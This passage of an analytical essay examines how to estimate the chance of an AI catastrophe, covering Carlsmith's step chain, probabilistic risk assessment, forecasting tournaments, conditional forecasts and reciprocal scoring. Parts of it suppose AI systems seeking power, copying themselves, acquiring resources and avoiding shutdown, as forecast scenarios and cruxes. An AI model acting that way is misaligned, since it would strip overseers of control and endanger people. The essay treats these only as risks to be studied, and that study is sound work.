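That error rate is fair to the physicists. Ord and colleagues cite a model suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones do. Studies suggest that hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. Experts can also leave something out of a model. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

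Even if the argument is flawed, the Earth may not be in danger, so the formula also needs the chance of disaster in that case, which is very hard to estimate. The table varies only that chance, keeping the claimed risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 0.3%.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster | Compared with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 3,000 times higher |
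| 1 in a million | 1 in 250 million | 4 times higher |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | The same |

The correction can therefore be enormous or nothing, depending on P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues accept that we have very little idea what this value should be, so they put the burden of proof on the people running the experiment. For CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), they suppose that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety case has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they see no reason to assume it is that low without a further argument.

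A sceptic can reply that when an argument is flawed, we normally go back to what we believed before we read it. Most people would give very long odds against any particular physics experiment destroying the planet, so 1 in 1,000 seems far too high. Ord and colleagues' main example of a real flaw also supports the sceptic. They say that the New York collider ran for five years on a safety report that was faulty because it did not account for the observation selection effect. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the effect, their bound on the risk was lower than the original. And if Thomas is right that survival counts as ordinary evidence, the omission may not have been a flaw.

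The formula is easier to defend as a limit on how small a risk anyone can claim. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a number that small, whatever physics it rests on. The LHC's years of safe operation don't show whether the risk was one in a million or one in 10⁴⁰, since a safe run was almost certain either way.

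A better way to lower the risk of error is to add independent arguments for the same conclusion. In their 2008 safety analysis of the LHC, Mangano and Steven Giddings argued that any microscopic black holes would evaporate. Black holes that didn't evaporate would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped harmlessly in the Earth. If both arguments failed, black holes dangerous enough to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, all three will fail one time in a million. The chance is higher if the arguments share assumptions, just as the two generators were exposed to the same flood.

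A small chance of a slip matters little for estimates as high as 2%. A 0.3% chance could raise 2% to at most 2.3%, even if the catastrophe were certain whenever there was a slip. Only much deeper doubt would close the gap between the experts' 2% and the AI panel's 6%. If the experts' view of AI had a 50% chance of being fundamentally wrong, and the risk were 10% in that case, the overall risk would be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. But doubt can also lower an estimate. If the AI panel's reasoning had a two-in-three chance of being wrong, and the risk were close to zero in that case, its 6% would fall to about 2%. Ord and colleagues say that their correction reliably raises an estimate only when the estimate is extremely low.

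Readers can also easily correct for a possible error twice. A safety report gives the result of one argument, but a forecaster asked for an overall probability should already have allowed for being wrong. A reader who adds an allowance to the experts' 2% needs some reason to think the experts left it out.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known attempt to break AI risk into steps is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in 2021 estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

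| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, act and understand strategy at a high level | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that people still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
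| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result, about 5%, can't be compared directly with the running pair because Carlsmith's deadline is twenty years later. The outcomes also differ, since people could permanently lose power without a tenth of them dying, and terrorists could kill a tenth of humanity using an AI that doesn't seek power.

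People can check some steps in the chain early. A reader who thinks that companies have now built such systems, and clearly have strong incentives to do so, can replace the first two probabilities with 100%, which raises the product to 9.9%. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Experiments on AI systems can provide evidence about the third and fourth steps. The fifth is mostly a judgement about how well people would fight back, and it is hard to see how anyone could test that safely.

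The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points makes the product 12%, and lowering each by ten points makes it 1.8%. Few people could defend their judgement of such steps to within ten points, yet the range from 1.8% to 12% includes both 2% and 6%.

A common objection to long chains is that they push the estimate down. titotal gives an example from August 2015, when the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later acknowledged that the estimate had been far too low.

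The multiplication was correct, but the likely mistake, as titotal explains, was to overlook how the stages were connected. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown unusual strength, and so is more likely to survive the later ones. If the chances had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the product would have been 14%. Similarly, in Carlsmith's chain, if AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, then people have found them hard to control. Someone who judges the fifth step by imagining today's world will set its probability too low.

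Chains can also leave out routes to disaster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six kinds of risk: cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage, geopolitical conflict, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Carlsmith's chain covers only loss of control. An estimate of the total risk of AI catastrophe would have to combine all the routes, and each one omitted makes the total too low, as the omitted causes did for the reactors.

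Chains are still useful, because a vivid story about disaster often seems more likely than it should, and multiplying the probabilities of its steps helps guard against this. But a forecaster should also estimate the probability of the whole disaster directly and investigate if the two answers disagree.

### Why uncertain steps give a lopsided answer

So far each step has had a single probability. In practice, forecasters are also unsure of these probabilities, and their uncertainty has a surprising effect on the product. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord pointed this out in a 2018 paper about alien civilisations, and others have since applied the idea to AI.

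If a catastrophe requires six steps, and the true probability of each is either 30% or 90%, with equal chances and independently of the others, then the average for each step is 60% and the average risk is 0.6^6, or 4.7%. But in about two-thirds of cases the risk is 2.0% or less, including the middle case, where three steps are at 90% and three at 30%. A few combinations with much higher risk raise the average. If all six steps are at 90%, which has a 1-in-64 chance, the risk is 53%.

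In a product of probabilities, one step at 1% limits the whole risk to 1% or less, because no other step can be higher than 100%. This is why the results bunch up near zero, with a long tail of high values.

In this example, the true risk from AI is more likely than not to be 2% or less, so people who conclude that it is probably low are correct in that sense. But the probability of catastrophe is still 4.7%. Anyone who is unsure which case is real should average the risk over all the cases, by the same rule that gave Ord and colleagues their formula. The median is useful for a different purpose. If most of the danger lies in a few cases, finding out whether we are in one of them may be very valuable.

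The example also assumes that the steps are unrelated. If the six probabilities are instead equally likely to be all 90% or all 30%, perhaps because they all depend on how hard it is to control advanced AI, each step still averages 60%, but the average risk rises from 4.7% to 27%. Connections between the uncertainties can therefore affect the result far more than the best guess for any one step.

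Two forecasters could have exactly the same beliefs about every step, yet one could report 4.7% by averaging while the other reported 2.0% as a typical value. A difference like this could explain part of the gap between 6% and 2% in the running pair, but readers cannot tell when a forecaster publishes only a final number.

### Adapting engineers' methods to AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to bring AI closer to the standards of the nuclear and aerospace industries. In probabilistic risk assessment, the general method that includes fault trees, analysts identify the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and add up the results.

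Wisakanto and colleagues explain why engineers can't simply apply the old method to AI. An engineer can combine the known failure rates of a power network's generators, transformers and breakers, but a modern AI model doesn't divide into parts like these. It may also behave differently after further training, and may fail in ways the diagram doesn't include. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

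Their version therefore begins with a systematic list of what an AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, so that assessors look beyond the dangers people usually talk about. The assessors trace how each item on the list could lead to harm in society and record their evidence and assumptions. They then place the likelihood and severity in broad bands, for instance a factor of ten wide, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

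Assessors can measure some of the inputs by testing the system, examining its inner workings and looking at how comparable systems behaved in use. For example, to judge whether an AI might gain access to sensitive information, they could list the possible attacks and test how often the system succeeds at them. They can measure much less when they ask how harm would spread through society, or what a system might do in a situation that no test has covered. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that testing gives only limited insight into hidden risks.

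The method improves on a bare guess mainly because someone else can check the reasoning. The untested parts remain untested, and some critics think no method of this kind is good enough to guide policy. The broad bands are a sensible response to the lack of data. If one band runs from 1% to 10%, an assessor using this method would have no reason to choose between 2% and 6%.

### The reasons behind the 6% and the 2%

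Both sides of the running comparison give reasons for their estimates, but those reasons don't amount to a model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, each AI model submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of the main sources it used. This lets readers check whether the AI model misread a source, but it helps less with checking the number, because a short rationale can support 6% about as well as 2%.

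The human experts also wrote down their reasons, and the Forecasting Research Institute has published a summary. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress would raise the risk by leaving less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

The experts' separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress come closest to a chain of steps on either side, and one step, the speed of progress, will be testable by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. If progress is rapid, most of the experts' disagreement with the AI panel disappears, because they already forecast 5% for that case.

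People can test one of the AI panel's other forecasts even sooner. The models predict the highest score that any AI will have reached on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines performance on many benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that their median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. A much higher score would be a reason to raise the panel's risk estimate, because the models gave a higher risk when they assumed faster progress.

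Neither test covers the step from very capable AI to more than 800 million deaths, and both estimates depend heavily on that step. The reasons given so far don't justify trusting one estimate more than the other. A reader has some reason to lean towards 2% if they expect governments to act effectively after an AI disaster that kills thousands, and towards 6% if they think the first serious disaster could itself kill a tenth of humanity.

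## Check the forecaster's record on questions that do resolve

The experts and AI models behind the 2% and the 6% also answer many questions that resolve within a few years. Doing better on those questions is a reason to trust a forecaster about a catastrophe in 2050 only if forecasters who are accurate over a few years also tend to judge rare events decades away well. The best evidence on whether they do comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022.

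### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted from June to October 2022. Roughly half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed the institute's research director, who designed the tournament with Philip Tetlock. Karger recalls that many people were relying on a table of personal estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. The organisers wanted estimates from many people answering the same carefully defined questions.

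Participants began by forecasting alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams. Next the organisers merged the teams into mixed ones, and finally they showed every team the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their numbers at each stage and had to explain them, which produced more than five million words of argument.

Every participant estimated the risks of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. The organisers set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, calculated with a proper scoring rule. They also paid prizes for the explanations that teammates voted most useful. A bonus payable in 2100 would motivate nobody, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers to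 the distant questions.

In a post written with the institute, Hadshar gives the final median estimates for AI:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
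| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The 2050 figures in the first two rows show an earlier version of the dispute between 2% and 6%, over almost the same event and the same date. The AI experts of 2022 gave estimates close to those of today's AI panel, and the superforecasters gave estimates well below those of today's human experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% and 1%. People sometimes quote these extinction figures as estimates for AI alone, as Karger does at one point in the interview.

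Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, so the experts weren't simply more worried about everything. Forecasters can consult a long record of natural risks. They have no such record for extinction from AI, and the two groups' estimates of that risk differed by a factor of about eight.

Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to readers who quoted the full report while discussing the institute's announcement. Karger remembers three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were plainly wrong and the questions would be dull. Their absence may have raised the superforecasters' median. He warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, and the same warning applies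 to the 2% and 6% figures.

### Four months of argument changed few minds

The AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6%, when participants first forecast alone, to 3% at the end. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger puts little weight even on this narrowing. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the change may partly reflect which participants stayed.

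Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime. The same participant found other people's notes hasty and hard to follow. Another had wanted video calls.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation. Forecasters who carefully weighed all the evidence should have learned from one another. Instead, they may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and had little reason to change their forecasts because they knew that no embarrassing result would arrive in their lifetimes. Karger and colleagues note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. Someone who sincerely thinks the danger will arrive late would do the same, so this is weak evidence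 of bias. The same people also overestimated how worried everyone else was about AI in the long run, which is stronger evidence.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public, by contrast, scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

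Forecasters found it easier to beat the public than to beat a very simple formula. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which limits what we can learn about catastrophes from their success. For the running question, the no-change rule would forecast zero risk every year, including any year in which the catastrophe occurred.

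Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. This is mildly encouraging for the running pair, since both numbers are medians. But a median removes only the errors that differ from person to person, not a mistake that most forecasters share.

They did make the same mistake about AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

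| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The ratios in the last column are Bayes factors in favour of the experts. The Olympiad result alone gives a factor of 3.7, more than the factor of 3 that a catastrophe before 2050 would give a forecast of 6% over one of 2%. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, but the true combined factor is much lower because the results aren't independent and a general surge in AI would make all four more likely. The combined factor also reflects only who better understood the speed of AI progress, not who better understood its danger.

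The experts' lead on AI may not reflect deeper understanding, because experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which put their forecasts closer to the outcome on AI but further from it on climate technology.

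### Why accuracy revealed so little about risk

The institute found that the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate forecasters did not tend to give either low or high estimates of AI risk, so their short-range accuracy gives a reader no reason to favor either.

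One possible reason is that 38 questions are too few to measure skill well, especially as most participants answered only some of them. Luck in the scores can hide a real relationship. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill. Researchers can then expect to observe a correlation of 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With 169 people, that is at the edge of statistical significance, so a study would miss the relationship about half the time.

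An effect of skill is also hard to find when nearly all the participants are skilled. Including less skilled people doesn't reveal an obvious pattern either. Members of the public were far less accurate than the participants, but their median estimate fell between those of the two expert groups. In the institute's public survey, they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts.

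The short-range questions may have been the wrong ones to ask. Karger's team compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and found that their median short-range forecasts hardly differed. When two groups give the same forecasts, no outcome can show which is right. Karger compares the problem to telling a flat line from an exponential curve near its start, where the two look alike. In 2024, before the results were in, he predicted that they would be unclear.

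Finally, skill may not carry over to rare events. Most research on forecasting uses questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, according to Karger, and a person can be good at telling 40% from 60% without being able to tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000. Questions about causes of death with known rates can test this ability. In the interview, Rodriguez first guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which is much closer to the correct answer of around 1 in 50,000.

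Karger hopes to work up from questions like this to harder ones, such as the chance of dying from lightning fifty years from now. Those would test forecasters better than more election questions would. They still wouldn't test forecasts of an AI catastrophe, which has no known rate to start from.

Forecasters also have a much worse record on what governments, companies and armies will do with AI than on AI capabilities. Nardo finds this split both in older predictions by a single person and in *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario by a team of forecasters. *AI 2027*'s technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by the middle of 2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. The weaker record matters here because whether very capable AI kills 800 million people depends heavily on what governments, companies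 and armies do with it.

A few forecasters with excellent records give higher estimates than the typical superforecaster. One reader of the institute's announcement named the forecasting group Samotsvety and the site Metaculus, which had both done well in a large 2023 contest. Metaculus's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 4%, nearly double the superforecasters' 2.13%. The reader admitted to having only a handful of examples and to already sharing the higher estimates when noticing them.

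### AI progress since the tournament

AI has continued to surprise forecasters, even though they have had several years to learn from these surprises. In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (Murphy et al., 2025) drew on 277 experts and reports a median of 60% by 2040. In November 2026, AI helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis.

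The surprise is how early the event happened, since a 60% forecast for something that then happens is not a mistake. If the experts had spread the 60% evenly over the years to 2040, they would have given success within the first fourteen months a chance of about 5%. Those who expected AI to improve over time should have put even less of the 60% in the first year.

Since 2022, human forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would advance. Whether this should raise the experts' 2% estimate depends on how sensitive that estimate is to the speed of AI progress.

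### What the pace of progress would change

A *conditional forecast* is a probability given on the assumption that some other event happens. Nobody can yet score a forecast of catastrophe by 2050, but if forecasters say how their estimate would change after some earlier event, a reader can adjust the estimate once that event happens.

The LEAP experts made forecasts of this kind when they put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute has published similar forecasts for 2030 and 2100. There is also a moderate scenario, so the experts' overall 2% should be an average of the three forecasts, weighted by the probability of each scenario.

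According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average expert in 2025 gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress a 23% chance, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The slow and rapid scenarios therefore contribute 0.28 × 1% + 0.23 × 5% = 1.43% to the overall 2%. The remaining 0.57% must come from moderate progress, so the risk in that scenario is 0.57% / 0.49, or about 1.2%. The last column below repeats the calculation for the other dates.

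| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Overall | Implied for moderate progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 1.2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 4.4% |

All three implied figures fall between the slow and rapid ones, as they should. For 2050, moderate progress looks almost as safe as slow progress, and the rapid scenario accounts for more than half of the total risk (1.15 of the 2 percentage points) even though its probability is less than a quarter. On these numbers, the experts' 2% depends largely on their judgment that rapid progress is unlikely.

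The weights are questionable, however. They are averages from a 2025 survey, while the risk estimates are medians from a 2026 survey. They also may not be probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a critical post about the panel, quotes the question, which asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. An expert who is sure progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% for rapid progress while believing its probability is close to zero.

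People's conditional forecasts may also be inconsistent with their other beliefs. In a survey after the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters who replied gave a median 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully replace human labour) arrived by 2070. Their median for extinction from AI without that condition was 0.225%. The median superforecaster in the tournament expected an advanced AI system by 2060. If "advanced AI" and "artificial general intelligence" meant the same thing, that forecast would imply at least a 50% chance of its arrival by 2070, and the risk without the condition should have been at least 0.5%. The definitions differed, which could explain the mismatch. Another possible explanation is that people give a conditional probability without working out what it implies for their other views.

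### Looking for questions that would settle the dispute

In the spring of 2023, the institute tried to find the most useful conditions directly. It recruited the concerned and sceptical groups, 11 people each, and asked them to find *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by about 2030 and change their minds the most. The median final estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

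The concerned group had begun at 25% and the sceptics at 0.10%, so neither moved far. The concerned group's change was partly a response to outside events. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

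One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both sides said the answer would matter to them. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning it would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

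The sceptics' answers help to explain why the figure is so small. They gave such a finding a probability of about 1%, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, an increase of less than one percentage point. Nearly all of the expected narrowing therefore has to come from the concerned group becoming less worried if years pass without such a finding.

Other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This group would also have changed its estimates considerably after a declared war of at least a year between major powers, because such a war might speed up investment in AI. The sceptics wanted evidence of new lethal technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power in harmful ways, because they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. A question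 that moves only one group can be very useful to that group but do little to bring the two groups' estimates closer together.

In the 2023 project, AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its capabilities were not strong cruxes. This seems to conflict with the LEAP experts' estimate, which is five times higher for rapid progress than for slow progress. The likely reason is that LEAP's rapid scenario, in which AI at least matches the best humans by 2030, is a much bigger step than a typical question in the 2023 project covered. The participants also differed, because the 2023 project deliberately recruited from the two extremes. A reader with less settled views could learn more from the same events.

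Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at most economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broad set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and the loss of half the population. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Someone who considers AI very dangerous in the long run can therefore give a low estimate for 2050. Unexpectedly fast or slow progress in AI should also matter more to the sceptics than a new argument about danger.

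### When a condition arrives early

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) includes a forecasting condition that turned out to be true already. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

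The median respondent expected AI to reach that level on the test after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that existing models had already done so.

The conditional forecast of 1.5% assumed several abilities, and the test confirmed only one, so the result doesn't by itself justify multiplying the risk by five. Doing so would raise the chance of at least one such epidemic over the 24 years from 2027 to 2050 from 7% to 30%. The experts also presumably chose 1.5% while picturing a world after 2030 in which AI had become generally more powerful. If a model passes the test years earlier, AI may be more dangerous than they thought, or the test may be easier to pass than they thought and a poorer sign of danger. We can't tell which from the forecast alone.

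The experts' estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI models had safeguards and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA was compulsory. The same condition could therefore justify very different estimates depending on how governments and companies respond, and forecasters have been worst at predicting that response.

### What 2030 can settle

Many more questions from the tournament and the 2023 project will resolve in 2030. The useful ones are those that bear on the danger from AI and on which the rival forecasters gave different probabilities. Questions on which they agreed will help little in judging which group forecasts better. For example, both groups in the tournament expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

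Participants in the tournament also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the Bayes factor will be 9 in favour of the experts. If he doesn't, it will be only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09, in favour of the superforecasters. This question is a much better test than the catastrophe itself, but it measures progress in AI, and only through one person's opinion. The METR question is more relevant to the danger because it is about abilities that an AI would need to escape human control.

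Government action may be even more informative, since the LEAP experts disagreed about whether early disasters would lead to protective rules. They gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count as such a restriction because the models were already public, but it is probably still some evidence about whether governments will act.

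By 2030 the institute will also be able to see whether people who forecast well over five to eight years view long-term risk differently from those who don't. This will test whether skill carries over to longer ranges, though 2050 will still be twenty years away.

A reader can adjust the running pair before then. If progress could only be slow or rapid, the experts' 2% would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress. Suppose the reader judges that the AI results since the survey closed in June 2026, including the Riemann proof, were three times as likely in a rapid world as in a slow one. The chance of rapid progress then rises to 50%, and the experts' estimate should rise to 3%. If the results were ten times as likely, the estimate should rise to about 4%. Earlier surprises such as the Olympiad gold don't count, because the experts already knew about them. Because the experts gave 5% even for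 rapid progress, someone who trusts their conditional forecasts can't reach the AI panel's 6% based on news about speed alone.

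## Score forecasters against one another

Organisers cannot award accuracy prizes for forecasts about 2050 or extinction in time to matter, so forecasters have little reason to work hard on these questions or to report unpopular beliefs. Peer-based scoring is meant to give them a reason by comparing their forecasts with other people's. Its weakness is that this comparison rewards agreement, and people can agree on something false.

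### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a simple version in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). An organiser recruits people with good track records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks everyone the same question. Each person tries to predict the other group's median forecast. The prize shrinks as the squared distance from that median grows, so the organiser never needs to know the answer to the question.

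Karger and colleagues explain why this could produce honest work by imagining that Anna, Bob and Charlie must each say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can't talk to one another, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, even the laziest, nobody gains by changing their answer alone.

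Now suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and that anyone who does it will reach the same number. They can win only by doing the work too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it.

The assumption that hard work leads everyone to the same number is doubtful for AI risk, because the two groups in the 2022 tournament remained far apart. A forecaster who believes the risk is 6% but expects the other group's median to be 2% will earn the most by reporting 2%.

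Private information causes a similar problem. Suppose a forecaster starts at 2% and then finds an obscure document that raises her estimate to 6%. If she thinks the other group's median has an even chance of reflecting the document, her best report is 4%. Karger and colleagues reply that large groups miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the document, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the other group's median will move only if whoever finds the document persuades the rest, and the tournament's participants rarely persuaded one another.

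### Two experiments with reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, and another competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of 17 superforecasters. The control group's prizes were awarded by lottery. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

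| Group | Error in best guesses | Error across the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecaster panel | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the panel did about as well on their best guesses as people who tried to match the outcome. The panel-matching group did slightly worse when the researchers also scored the high and low ends of the forecasts. Both groups clearly beat the control group. The panel-matching group spent a median of 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 for the control group.

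This is good evidence that a peer-based prize can make people try harder. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the participants were trying to match people who had a reason to be accurate. No panel could have that incentive when forecasting extinction. The questions were also about quantities with plenty of past data, not rare events.

In the second experiment, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated in the summer of 2020 how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, first under existing policies and then under each of 13 alternatives. Subtracting the estimate for an alternative from the estimate for existing policies gives the number of lives the alternative was expected to save. No one can ever check that number, because the same year can't happen both with the alternative and without it.

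The teams had no contact but ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to work best, saving more than 40,000 lives. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as placing a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people low on the list. But it found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had considered the best single policy.

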